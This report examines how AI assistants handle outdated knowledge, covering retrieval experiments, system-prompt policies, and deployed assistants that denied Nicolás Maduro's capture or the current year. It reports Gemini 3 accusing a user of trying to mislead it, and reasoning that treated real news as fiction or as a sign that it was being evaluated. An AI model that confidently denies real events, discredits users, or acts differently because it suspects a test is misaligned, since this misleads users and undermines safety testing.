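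| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The low scores in the first column are partly due to missing information. If a document is from 2019 and the question is from 2023, the advice may still apply, or somebody may have withdrawn it in 2021. The model can't tell which unless it has learned about the change. Once the prompt states when the advice expired, the model only has to compare two dates, which the large models do almost perfectly.

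A search system should therefore give the model any expiry dates it has, and any notices that a document has been replaced. A news article that says "currently" rarely has either, so the model still has to estimate how likely the fact is to have changed.

Asking the model whether a document is outdated may not help. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents "superseded", but also 39 of the 87 current ones. With an instruction to follow the outdated document, it failed on 35 of 53 questions that it had answered correctly without one.

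To see how the question date affects the answer, the researchers copied the model's internal state at that date from one prompt into the other. This changed the answer about as much as changing the date itself. That result was almost guaranteed at the first layer, because the prompts differed only in the date.

In Llama 3.1 70B, three quarters of the effect had reached the end of the prompt by layer 39. Attention heads carried much of it there. These heads also helped the model compare ordinary dates and numbers, so the models evidently use a general mechanism for comparison. But this analysis covered only 20 cases per model, all chosen because the model already preferred the right answer on both dates, so it doesn't explain why the models fail in other cases.

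### When the search also finds a newer page

Outdated pages do less harm if the model also has the right ones. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 144 questions and fixed sets of pages. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8 per cent correctly when given only the right pages, and 64.6 per cent when given outdated pages as well.

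The model's accuracy fell to 55.6 per cent when the set also included pages on related subjects, many of them newer than the right page. For example, a recent page about a United States record could seem to update an older page about the world record. Accuracy fell to 34.0 per cent when the researchers also added invented claims and old pages with new publication dates, and hid the web addresses. Always choosing the newest page would be a bad rule here, because that page may cover a different subject or be an old page with a new date.

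Swapping the timestamps of correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, so the models did use the dates. But showing the date doesn't always help much. Phan and Nguyen gave seven small models both an old and a new passage about Vietnam's provinces, and 14 to 30 per cent of the models' answers were outdated. Printing each passage's date reduced that share by at most 4 points. Conflicting documents also seemed to limit the benefit of search on TempoMed-Bench.

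Software can sort pages by date before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues ranked pages by both relevance and recency, which reduced failures by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were right, but the software never selected the up-to-date document when they were wrong.

A retrieved page may even affect what the model takes to be today's date. In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026), Phan and Nguyen report that search agents adopted past dates from the pages they found, even though their system prompt gave the current time.

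### A two-year-old page and a one-year-old memory

Suppose a user asks on 5 December 2026 how many provinces and centrally run cities Vietnam has. The prompt gives today's date. A search finds a page from December 2024 with the sentence "Vietnam currently has 63 provinces and centrally run cities". The model's own knowledge runs to December 2025 and includes the reform that reduced the number to 34. A careful model would work in this order:

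1. Take the question date, 5 December 2026, from the prompt.
2. Attach the page's date to its claim: in December 2024, Vietnam had 63. If somebody republished an older text that month, the claim may be older still.
3. Date its own knowledge: the number fell to 34 on 1 July 2025 and was still 34 in December 2025.
4. Compare the periods. The two numbers don't conflict, because 63 was right before the reform and 34 after it.
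5. Estimate the chance of another change in the year since December 2025. If such a number changes once in ten years on average, the chance that 34 still holds is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent.

If the model applied the survival formula to the page alone, it would give 63 an 82 per cent chance of still being right, even though its training data already included the change. It would make a similar mistake if it always treated retrieved text as newer than its training data. But if its training data on Vietnam ended in 2023, the page would be the newer source, even with a training cutoff of December 2025.

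A good answer would be "Vietnam had 34 at the end of 2025, after a reform that July. The page's figure of 63 predates the reform. I have no information from 2026, but another change since then is unlikely." The number is still 34. However, if the user asked how many of the 34 are cities, the model would need a newer page to answer correctly, because Đồng Nai, Quảng Ninh and Bắc Ninh became centrally run cities in 2026. Without that page, its answer would be three too low.

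Agreement between the page and the model's memory can also mislead. A page from December 2024 and a memory from December 2025 would both name Keir Starmer as the British prime minister. The page shouldn't raise the model's estimate for 2026 above 63 per cent, because it contains no evidence about that year.

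## What happened in deployed assistants

In the experiments with dates and documents, researchers decided what each model received. In a product such as ChatGPT, the model and the software around it decide for each question whether to search, and the user may not notice whether they did. Evidence from these products is less controlled, but it includes cases where an assistant had a search tool and didn't use it, a failure that tests with fixed documents can't show.

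### Two assistants denied a real event

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in an attack on Caracas. Within hours, Brian Barrett, executive editor of Wired, asked four AI assistants about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and denied that the United States had invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers from the web, also denied the capture. Claude stated its training cutoff and then searched for newer information, and Google's Gemini confirmed the event.

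Barrett asked the AI critic Gary Marcus for an explanation the same day. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus adds that ChatGPT had offered reasons for the user's supposed confusion, such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Several news organizations had reported the capture by then.

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024, fifteen months before the raid, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a commentary by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Without searching the web, the model could truthfully have said that Maduro was in power in September 2024 and that it had no later information.

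The question was also evidence that something had changed. Perplexity's answer objected to its "premise", so Barrett had evidently asked about the capture as a fact, and people ask such questions much more often about things that have happened. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the question = odds before × (chance of the question if it happened ÷ chance of the question if it didn't)

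Suppose a model puts the chance of such a capture at 1 per cent over fifteen months, and people are 25 times as likely to ask this question if it has happened as if it hasn't. The question raises the odds from 1:99 to 25:99, a probability of about 20 per cent. On the illustrative scores used earlier, a flat denial is already slightly worse than saying nothing at that probability. If people are 200 times as likely to ask, the probability is about 67 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a popular hoax would also lead people to ask. But a model that doesn't treat the question as evidence will be far too sure of its old information.

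### Old training data or a missed search

Wired described the wrong answers as "expected behavior" for systems with a training cutoff, and Marcus likewise told Barrett that pure language models are inevitably stuck in the past. The Tow Center disagreed. It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was inconsistent decisions about when to search.

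The two explanations concern different parts of the same sum:

P(wrong) = P(no search) × P(wrong | no search) + P(search) × P(wrong | search)

The training cutoff explains why an answer from memory is likely to be wrong, but not why the assistant answered from memory. Suppose an assistant searches for 90 per cent of questions about breaking news, gets 3 per cent of those wrong, and always gives a false answer when it doesn't search. Its error rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 12.7 per cent. Perfect search results would lower that only to 10 per cent, while searching every time would lower it to 3 per cent. The developer could also train the model to withhold an answer when it hasn't searched, which would remove most of the false answers without adding any searches.

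Searching every time costs money and makes users wait, so companies use software to determine from the question and its context whether to use extra tools. They don't disclose how this automated routing works. Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the system had flagged Barrett's question as "likely fraud" and so had given it fewer computing resources.

The Tow Center calls such a failure a product defect, since the companies advertise live search as the remedy for old training data. It also objects to Wired's advice to remember that assistants may be stuck in the past, because users can't see the signals that determine whether an assistant searches. This is the better argument, particularly for Perplexity, whose own explanation was about routing.

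The test on 5 January is weaker evidence than it appears, though. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing from Barrett and found the problem apparently fixed, so the Tow Center may have tested a repaired product. Chance could also explain the result. If ChatGPT searched for this question with probability *s* each time, it would skip the search on the first try and search on the second with probability (1 − *s*) × *s*, which is 25 per cent for *s* = 0.5 and 9 per cent for *s* = 0.9. Neither a repair nor a lucky second try would change the model's training data, so the Tow Center's main conclusion stands. Measuring how often ChatGPT skipped the search that morning would have required asking the same question many times within an hour.

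In the days after the US raid that captured Maduro, a reporter for Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok the same questions about the capture, and most of the answers were accurate. But in April, In That Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026) described a long dispute in which ChatGPT still rejected the claim that the capture had happened. This is one blogger's experience, so it doesn't show how common such disputes were three months after the event.

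### A correct date on a false denial

Perplexity answered that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025", which was true of late 2025. The Tow Center therefore calls the answer technically accurate, though it criticizes the tone. Calling it accurate is too generous, because the date applies to only one of the answer's claims.

| Claim in Perplexity's answer | Time the claim covers | Correct on 3 January 2026? |
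|---|---|---|
| Maduro is president "as of late 2025" | Late 2025 | Yes |
| No US invasion has led to Maduro's capture | Everything up to the time of the answer | No |
| Reports of a capture probably come from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios | The reports the user has seen | No |

The second claim is in the present perfect, as in "there has been no invasion". This tense covers a period that reaches up to the moment of speaking, so it implies "now". Evidence from late 2025 couldn't support a claim about January 2026. The assistant had the date it needed to catch this problem, but the date had no effect on the rest of the answer.

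A benchmark that gives full marks for a name with a valid date would have passed the first claim and might have missed the other two. Re-anchoring works only if the rest of the answer keeps to the same date, as in "My information ends in late 2025, when Maduro was president. I can't tell from it whether the United States has captured him since."

The false denial was also more harmful than a stale answer that only named Maduro as president. Barrett's question showed that he had already seen the news, and the answer gave him reasons to disbelieve it. The Tow Center worries that such answers will persuade people that somebody has manipulated them.

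### A model that rejected the year

A model can also deny the current date. On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model without an internet connection. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its training text ran only through 2024, and it denied that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model rejected each of Karpathy's attempts to prove the date and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. Once it could search the web, it accepted the year and apologized.

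Other people replied to Karpathy's post with similar stories. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) mentions users who had tried to convince language models of facts such as who led a country.

Some distrust of users is reasonable, because people do tell models false things to see what happens. But Gemini 3 had reason to doubt that it was 2024 without trusting Karpathy. A developer must finish collecting text before it finishes training a model, and testing and release come later still. No member of the public could have used Gemini 3 in 2024, so the model should have assigned that year almost no probability even before Karpathy wrote anything.

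A better default for a model without a clock is to assume that the present is later than its training data by an unknown amount. If a developer releases a model ten months after its cutoff and people use it evenly over the next two years, the average question arrives 22 months after the cutoff. The model can then treat an unfamiliar date as ordinary, while still checking any surprising news that comes with it.

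Van Adrichem and colleagues' small open models also didn't reliably update their sense of the present when given a date. This similarity suggests that the same mechanism may have been at work in Gemini 3, but Karpathy saw only the conversation, which isn't enough to tell.

### Real news treated as fiction

Giving Gemini 3 the date didn't always solve the problem. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a case where its author asked the model to help edit a draft of a newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, which Google displays in lightly summarized form, the model treated that date as the future and the newsletter as fiction.

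The reasoning cited the date as one sign that the draft was invented. It also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, as imaginary. In another chat, the author asked Gemini 3 to find recent news and later asked whether it was in an evaluation set up by researchers. Its reasoning then denied that Gemini 3 existed.

In February 2026 another user was still seeing this regularly, with search switched on. Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth when asked who led the US Department of War, but in its reasoning it took the news pages' 2026 dates and references to a second Trump term as signs of satire or an alternate reality. For another question, it counted the date in its prompt as evidence that somebody was testing it.

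A test that marked only the final answer would have given the Hegseth reply full marks. The wrong assumption still matters because it can change how the model interprets its task. The newsletter's author needed an editor who would notice false statements about real companies. Gemini treated the text as fiction and planned to edit it for flow, clarity and "internal consistency", none of which requires the statements to be true.

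The risk is greater when a model can act. An assistant that mistakes a real email account for a simulation might send messages it would otherwise have checked with the user, and one that mistakes a real emergency for a story might continue the story. Neither report describes such a case. The confusion also complicates safety testing, because a model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested. If the date "2026" alone can prompt that belief, testers can't easily tell whether a model has recognized an artificial situation or is only reacting to a date it didn't expect.

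Visible reasoning is limited evidence of what produced an answer. Google's summary may change the wording, and people are more likely to post strange passages than dull ones. The forecasting experiments by Li and colleagues also showed that written reasoning can leave out information that affects the answer. The posted passages show that the system generated the fiction or test explanation in response to ordinary requests, but not how often it does so or whether a given answer would have been different without that explanation.

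### What 22 broadcasters found

The best source on how often assistants get the news wrong is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The main results are in the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked accuracy, sourcing and context, and whether the assistant distinguished opinion from fact.

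Each broadcaster asked the same 30 core questions, and some added questions about local matters. The journalists found at least one significant issue, meaning something that could materially mislead the user, in 45 per cent of the answers. They found problems with sources in 31 per cent and major problems with accuracy in 20 per cent.

Radiodays Europe's *Facts In, Facts Out* reports significant issues in 76 per cent of Gemini's answers, 37 per cent of Copilot's, 36 per cent of ChatGPT's and 30 per cent of Perplexity's. The last three average about 34 per cent, so Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. The EBU attributes Gemini's result largely to poor sourcing, so the result is not a reliable measure of how often Gemini gave outdated facts.

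The 20 per cent with major accuracy problems includes both invented details and outdated information, so it is best read as an upper limit on how often the journalists found a seriously outdated answer. Assistants refused to answer less than 1 per cent of the time.

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the study, defines out-of-date information in almost the same way as a stale answer is defined here. It also has a separate category for mistakes about the order of events, including failures to recognize that something has already happened. These examples come from the two categories:

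| Assistant and question | What the answer claimed | What was true when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: "Who is the Pope?" | Pope Francis was the current pope | Francis had died, and Leo XIV was pope |
| Copilot: "What does NATO do?" | NATO had 30 members, and Sweden hadn't joined | NATO had 32 members, including Sweden |
| Copilot: "Why were NASA astronauts stuck in space?" | They were expected back in February 2025 | It was June, and they had returned |
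| Gemini: "Can Trump run for a third term?" | Trump's re-election was hypothetical | Trump had won the 2024 election |

ChatGPT's answer about the Pope cited a page that contained the right name. Searching was therefore not enough, because the assistant had newer information available and still gave the old answer. (The toolkit credits this example to the Swedish-language service of Finland's Yle, and Radiodays Europe credits it to Radio France. Both broadcasters asked the question, so both may have received the same answer.)

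Copilot made the opposite mistake about NATO by accurately reporting a 2023 article that was out of date. A rule to prefer retrieved pages to memory would have helped with the error about the Pope but not with this one. Copilot needed to check the article's date and look for a newer page.

Getting the answer about the astronauts right required even less information. An assistant that knows it is June can tell that an expected return date in February has passed. It can't be certain they returned then, since plans change, but it can restate the claim as "According to an earlier report, they were due back in February" and check what happened.

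In the German broadcaster's own results, reported in DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, assistants still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor about a month after Friedrich Merz took over. They also named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO, although Mark Rutte had replaced him in October 2024. The Scholz error could come from a delay in finding new pages, but the Stoltenberg error is harder to excuse because Rutte had been in the job for more than half a year.

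The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome. They want AI companies to ask permission before using their journalism and to pay for it, and DW's director general used the results to call for regulation. Whether an omission is "significant" is partly a matter of judgement, so that interest could have affected the percentages, but it couldn't have affected plain facts such as who was pope. The 30 questions also weren't a random sample of what people ask assistants, and wrong answers about the news are weak evidence about answers on stable subjects.

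ASIS International reports that significant issues in the BBC's results fell from 51 per cent in an earlier study, published in February 2025, to 37 per cent in the later round. These figures cover all kinds of error, so they don't show whether stale answers became less common.

### Asking the same questions every day

Those figures describe assistants from the middle of 2025, and companies have since replaced the models behind them. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Use of AI chatbots for news grew in the meantime, from 7 per cent of online news consumers in 2025 to 10 per cent of respondents in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's yearly survey.

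The British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* later in 2026. The charity's staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand on five criteria. One was timeliness, which covers whether an answer is current and whether it reflects that the model's knowledge may be out of date.

The first report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed matters such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, but the assistants sometimes presented outdated information as current or didn't recognize that a policy or figure had changed. Full Fact points out that these errors can have consequences when the answer concerns somebody's rights or entitlements. For example, a person who is given last year's eligibility rule may never apply for help that is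 now available.

So assistants were still giving stale answers in the second half of 2026, which is consistent with the outdated provinces that Phan and Nguyen found in models from that period. Full Fact's summary doesn't give an overall rate of stale answers, and 22 questions couldn't establish one for everything people ask. Asking an assistant every question on all 70 days would produce 1,540 answers, but they would still cover only 22 subjects.

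Repeating a question daily is better for measuring delay and inconsistency. When a benefit rate changes, testers can count the days until an assistant first gives the new figure and see whether it later goes back to the old one. A long delay followed by steady right answers would suggest that the assistant depends on slow updates to its model or search index. Answers that switch back and forth, like ChatGPT's two replies about Maduro, would be a reason to examine how the product decides when to search. If testers record the date, the search results and the full answer each time, they can tell whether the assistant failed to search or found a page and ignored it.

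## What developers tell their models to do

An assistant that gives an outdated name may have ignored an instruction to warn the user or search, or it may never have had one. Developers' published instructions show which policy a company chose, but they are weak evidence of how its models behave. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did something very stupid. By the same reasoning, an instruction not to deny recent events suggests that some earlier model denied them, but it doesn't show that the instruction solved the problem.

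Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps and keeps the old versions online, so its policy is the easiest to follow over time.

### Two prompts from autumn 2025

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025 and Haiku 4.5 in mid-October. In the prompts for both, Anthropic gives January 2025 as the end of Claude's reliable knowledge and asks Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in January 2025" would when talking to someone from the current date. Software inserts the current date into the prompt.

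Unlike Rip Van Winkle, such a person knows how much time has passed. Asked in October 2025 who governs Germany, they would say that Olaf Scholz was chancellor in January and that they don't know what has happened since, rather than "Olaf Scholz is the chancellor". The comparison implies re-anchoring, though Anthropic doesn't prescribe specific wording.

The two prompts differ in what Claude should do next.

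| Anthropic's instruction | Model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as an informed person from January 2025 would | Both | Re-anchoring, by implication |
| Give the latest information from before the cutoff and add that things may have changed | Haiku 4.5 | Temporal uncertainty, but without a probability |
| Neither agree with nor deny claims about later events | Haiku 4.5 | Withholding |
| Tell the user that they can turn on web search | Haiku 4.5 | Leaving the search to the user |
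| Search for current news without asking permission | Sonnet 4.5 | Looking it up |
| Take special care to search for deaths, elections, appointments and major incidents | Sonnet 4.5 | Looking it up, for facts that can change in a day |
| Avoid overconfidence about what a search does or doesn't find | Sonnet 4.5 | Uncertainty about retrieved text |
| Mention the cutoff only when it is relevant | Both | Flat assertion for most other questions |

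The two prompts probably apply one policy to two situations, rather than reflecting different views of how cautious a model should be. Sonnet's is written for chats where Claude has a search tool, and Haiku's for chats where the user has switched search off. By November 2026, Anthropic's index page, *System prompts*, said that for current models the company publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats without web search. It doesn't publish the versions it uses in chats with search. Sonnet 4.5's prompt is therefore a rare public example of Anthropic's instructions on when to search.

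Anthropic's *election safeguards update* describes giving Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 more than 600 prompts about the 2026 US midterms to test whether the models searched when they should. The examples in the update all mention 2026, which is a strong hint that the answer needs recent information, so a question with no date, such as "Who is my senator?", would be a harder test.

Haiku's rule against denying later events would have ruled out ChatGPT's flat denial that US forces had captured Maduro. But the rule also stops Claude from treating the user's question as evidence.

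### How the wording changed

Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) is a page with prompts from November 2025 and January 2026. In these, Anthropic tells Claude that it "often can't know" about events after its training cutoff, whereas Haiku's earlier prompt told it that it can't. Anthropic also explains that Claude should neither agree with nor deny claims about such events because it can't check them with search turned off.

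Anthropic told its next model to give more warnings. *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) begins with a version from 5 February 2026. Under that version, Claude was to say so whenever it wasn't "absolutely certain" that what it recalled was true and relevant, and to suggest web search whenever later events could have made its knowledge out of date. By 30 October, Anthropic had cut the section from about 250 words to about 140, dropped the word "absolutely", and limited the rule on later events to claims that Claude "can't verify without search".

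The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, has nearly the same short wording, with a cutoff at the end of June 2026. It also tells Claude to say so when it states a web address, figure, name or other specific fact that it can't verify, and to say that it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one. These two rules are mainly about invented details, but they also apply to re-anchoring, because a model can invent a source date. The version of 9 November in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has neither rule.

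Suppose a user without web search asks Fable 5.1 in December 2026 who the British prime minister is. If the model follows the prompt, it would answer something like "As of June 2026 it was Keir Starmer, but that may be out of date, and you could check with web search." The name would be out of date, because Burnham took office less than three weeks after the end of June, but the user would know to check it.

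The answer wouldn't include the chance that Starmer had left, because none of these prompts requires a probability. That chance is about 20 per cent in early December, using the survival formula with one change every two years. The chance that a program's latest version has been replaced after a year and a half is 59 per cent. Claude could give the same warning in both cases and still follow its instructions.

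The prompt also doesn't set a threshold for when Claude should warn that a fact may be out of date. Taken literally, "Wherever its knowledge could be superseded, Claude says so" would require a warning about the capital of France. Anthropic evidently doesn't intend that, since elsewhere in the prompt it asks Claude to keep caveats brief and mention its cutoff only when relevant. Claude has to judge which facts change often enough to need a warning.

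Anthropic is much stricter about medicine for children. In the autumn 2026 prompts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, a section on over-the-counter medicines tells Claude to find the product's label and report the dose on it. If it can't search or can't find the label, it shouldn't give a number from memory. Anthropic's stated reason is that small errors are dangerous for infants. It doesn't mention outdated doses, but the rule guards against those too. The rule also fits the earlier scoring example, with its 20-point penalty for a wrong answer.

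### Facts that Anthropic writes in by hand

Anthropic's prompts for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both include a short passage on the US election of November 2024, which states that Donald Trump "is the current president of the United States" and took office on 20 January 2025. The inauguration was eleven days before Claude's reliable knowledge cutoff, so the training data should already have covered it.

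Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains why Anthropic included the passage about Trump's presidency. The models had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, and their training data had little text about his second term, so they would deny that he was president. Anthropic removed the passage for Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, and Willison attributes the removal to that model's later cutoff of January 2026. The later version of the prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* also omits the passage.

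The cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 share a stated cutoff of May 2025. Anthropic left the passage out of both published prompts for Opus 4.5, then restored it for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 may have answered correctly without it, or Anthropic may have noticed the problem only later. Either way, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 needed to be told about an event from four months before its cutoff. This fits the experiments in which models had learned a newer answer but still gave an older one.

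The correction itself uses a word whose meaning depends on the date. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic was still telling Opus 4.6 that Trump was the "current president", which was true. The passage gives a start date but no end date. Trump's term runs until 20 January 2029, and if Opus 4.6 were still in use with the same prompt after that, the passage would cause the kind of error it was meant to prevent.

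The word "current" in a system prompt stays accurate only as long as someone keeps the prompt up to date. Between 30 October and 9 November, Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in the list of most recent models in Opus 4.6's prompt. But old wording can survive an update. In Opus 5's prompt, Anthropic tells the model that its software sometimes redirects questions from Fable models to Opus 5, and that users may be confused because "it's very recent!" That wording was still there on 9 November, although Anthropic had released Fable 5 with safeguards of this kind in June.

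A newer correction in the same prompt, a notice about US export controls, is better designed. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with the controls, and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May, so without the notice it might deny that this had happened. According to Willison (2026), the notice is there to stop Claude from giving incorrect answers about the export controls. Anthropic gives the date of each event and explains that Claude knows about them only from the notice. It tells Claude to confirm them if asked, and to look for newer information when it can search.

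The notice is undated. Anthropic warns in it that things may have developed "since this notice", but Claude can infer only that it was written after access returned on 1 July. Willison quoted it on 9 August, so by 9 November it was at least three months old. Adding the month of writing, such as "written in August 2026", would let Claude estimate how far to trust the notice.

Another correction, in Opus 4.6's prompt since February 2026, concerns eating disorder helplines. Claude is supposed to refer people who need help to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, and not to suggest the helpline of a similar organization, NEDA, because that line has been "permanently disconnected". Plenty of old web pages presumably still recommend it. Saying how old the information is would be of little use here, since somebody in distress needs a number that works. Adding the new fact to the prompt is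 a good policy for a few cases like this, but developers can only correct the stale answers that somebody has noticed.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic's constitution

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first draft, from May 2024, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The February 2025 version lists outdated information among the causes of uncertainty, and suggests that a model express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. That threshold is more useful than whether new events could have changed a fact, because it would require a warning about who is prime minister but not about whether Paris is the capital of France.

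OpenAI's ranking matches the order of the illustrative scores used earlier (+1, +0.7, 0, −0.5 and −4), with a dated answer counting as a hedged one. But the order alone doesn't determine which answer a model should give. If Starmer has a 63 per cent chance of still being in office, those scores give a dated answer +0.26 and a flat one −0.84. If a confident wrong answer scored −0.6 instead of −4, the order would stay the same, but the flat answer would score about +0.41 and beat the dated one. The ranking is therefore compatible with giving either the dated or the flat answer, depending on how harmful a developer thinks a stale answer is.

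Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, is similarly general. It says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also counts technically true statements as deceptive if Claude uses them to create a false impression. This matters for re-anchoring because "as of late 2025, Maduro is president" can be true and still lead a reader to think nothing has changed.

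Companies also differ in how a model gets the date. In August 2025, developers noticed that GPT-5 could give the current date through OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model, even when their prompts didn't include it. OpenAI was adding the date in a hidden prompt. GPT-5.5 also had the date in Phan and Nguyen's checks. Adding the date prevents the worst mistakes about the year, but a developer who wants to test a model as if it were 2023 may not realize that the hidden prompt gives a different date.

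Meta's template for Llama 3.1 puts two dates before the conversation, a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and today's date. If the surrounding software doesn't supply today's date, the template uses 26 July 2024. In December 2026, that default would imply that the model's knowledge was seven months old, when it was nearly three years old. If a chief executive has roughly a one-in-four chance of leaving each year, the model should put the chance that the same person still has the job at about 48 per cent, but with the default date it would put it at 87 per cent. A wrong date may be worse than none, because it gives the model a reason to trust its old information.

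Google suggested that developers tell Gemini 3 Flash, a model from December 2025, to use the supplied date when writing search queries and to remember that the year is 2025. Anyone who copied that sentence into a product had to change it within weeks, when the year ended.

(Whether a model makes good use of a correct date is a separate matter, and the experiments on dates in prompts had mixed results.)

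### One cutoff or two

Most developers publish a single cutoff for each model. Anthropic distinguishes the training data cutoff from the reliable knowledge cutoff, which is often earlier and which it defines as the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The reliable dates below come from the system prompts, except for Fable 5's, and most of the training dates come from an Anthropic help page. Both dates for Fable 5 come from the specifications in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*.

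| Model | Reliable knowledge | Training data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 | 6 months |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | August 2025 | 3 months |
| Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 | None |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | January 2026 | None |

The reliable date is a developer's estimate of something like the effective cutoff. It is more useful to a model than the training cutoff, because training data contains relatively little text about the last few months before the training cutoff. But it is a single date, while effective cutoffs vary by subject.

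A six-month difference in where Claude's evidence ends can change which answer is best. Suppose somebody asked Haiku 4.5 on 15 October 2025 who a company's chief executive was. If Claude's evidence ended in January, the chance that the name was still correct was about 84 per cent, and on the illustrative scores Claude should have given a dated answer. If it ended in July, the chance was about 95 per cent, and an undated answer would have been slightly better. The earlier date is the safer assumption unless Claude has learned something about the company from those six months.

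The gap also exposes a flaw in Haiku's prompt. Leo XIV became pope in May 2025, after the reliable date but before the training cutoff, so the training data probably covered his election. Yet Anthropic tells Claude in the prompt that it can't know about events after January and should neither agree with nor deny claims about them. If a user mentioned the new pope, Claude couldn't confirm the election, even if the data covered it. The later wording, "often can't know", would allow Claude to confirm it.

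Publishing two dates helps only if readers can find them. In its current overview of models, Anthropic gives a single cutoff date, June 2026, for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and refers readers to its Transparency Hub for the two separate dates. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026, according to the hub. Burnham had become prime minister in July, so going by the overview's date, nobody should have relied on the model to name him from memory, even on its release day.

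### What the instructions leave open

The clearest gap is the API, where the published prompts don't apply, as Anthropic states on its index page. A developer who builds a product on Claude therefore has to supply the date, the cutoff and any rule about old information. An earlier version of the page, from March 2026, gave the current date as an example of what the prompt provides. If a developer leaves the date out, none of the instructions above covers which year Claude should assume, and it could fall back on the last year in its training data. Willison regrets that Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompts for its coding tool, Claude Code, or its office agent, Cowork. Both do work in which the latest version of a program often matters.

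The published rules on cutoffs concern what Claude remembers, and they also leave open how to date a "currently" in text that the user supplies. If somebody pastes in an undated company profile and asks for a summary, Claude could repeat its "currently", attribute the claim to the profile, or warn that the claim may be old, and all three seem compatible with the prompts. Even in Sonnet 4.5's search instructions, Anthropic doesn't tell Claude to compare a page's date with the date of its own knowledge.

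Long conversations raise a smaller problem. If the software fills in the date only when a chat begins, the model will still have the old date when a user returns three weeks later. Users can also switch models partway through, so Anthropic notes in its prompt for Fable 5.1 that earlier messages giving a different cutoff may be accurate. But it doesn't say what Claude should do with facts in those messages. An earlier model may have written "the current prime minister is Keir Starmer" from older training data, and the newer model then reads that sentence as part of today's conversation.
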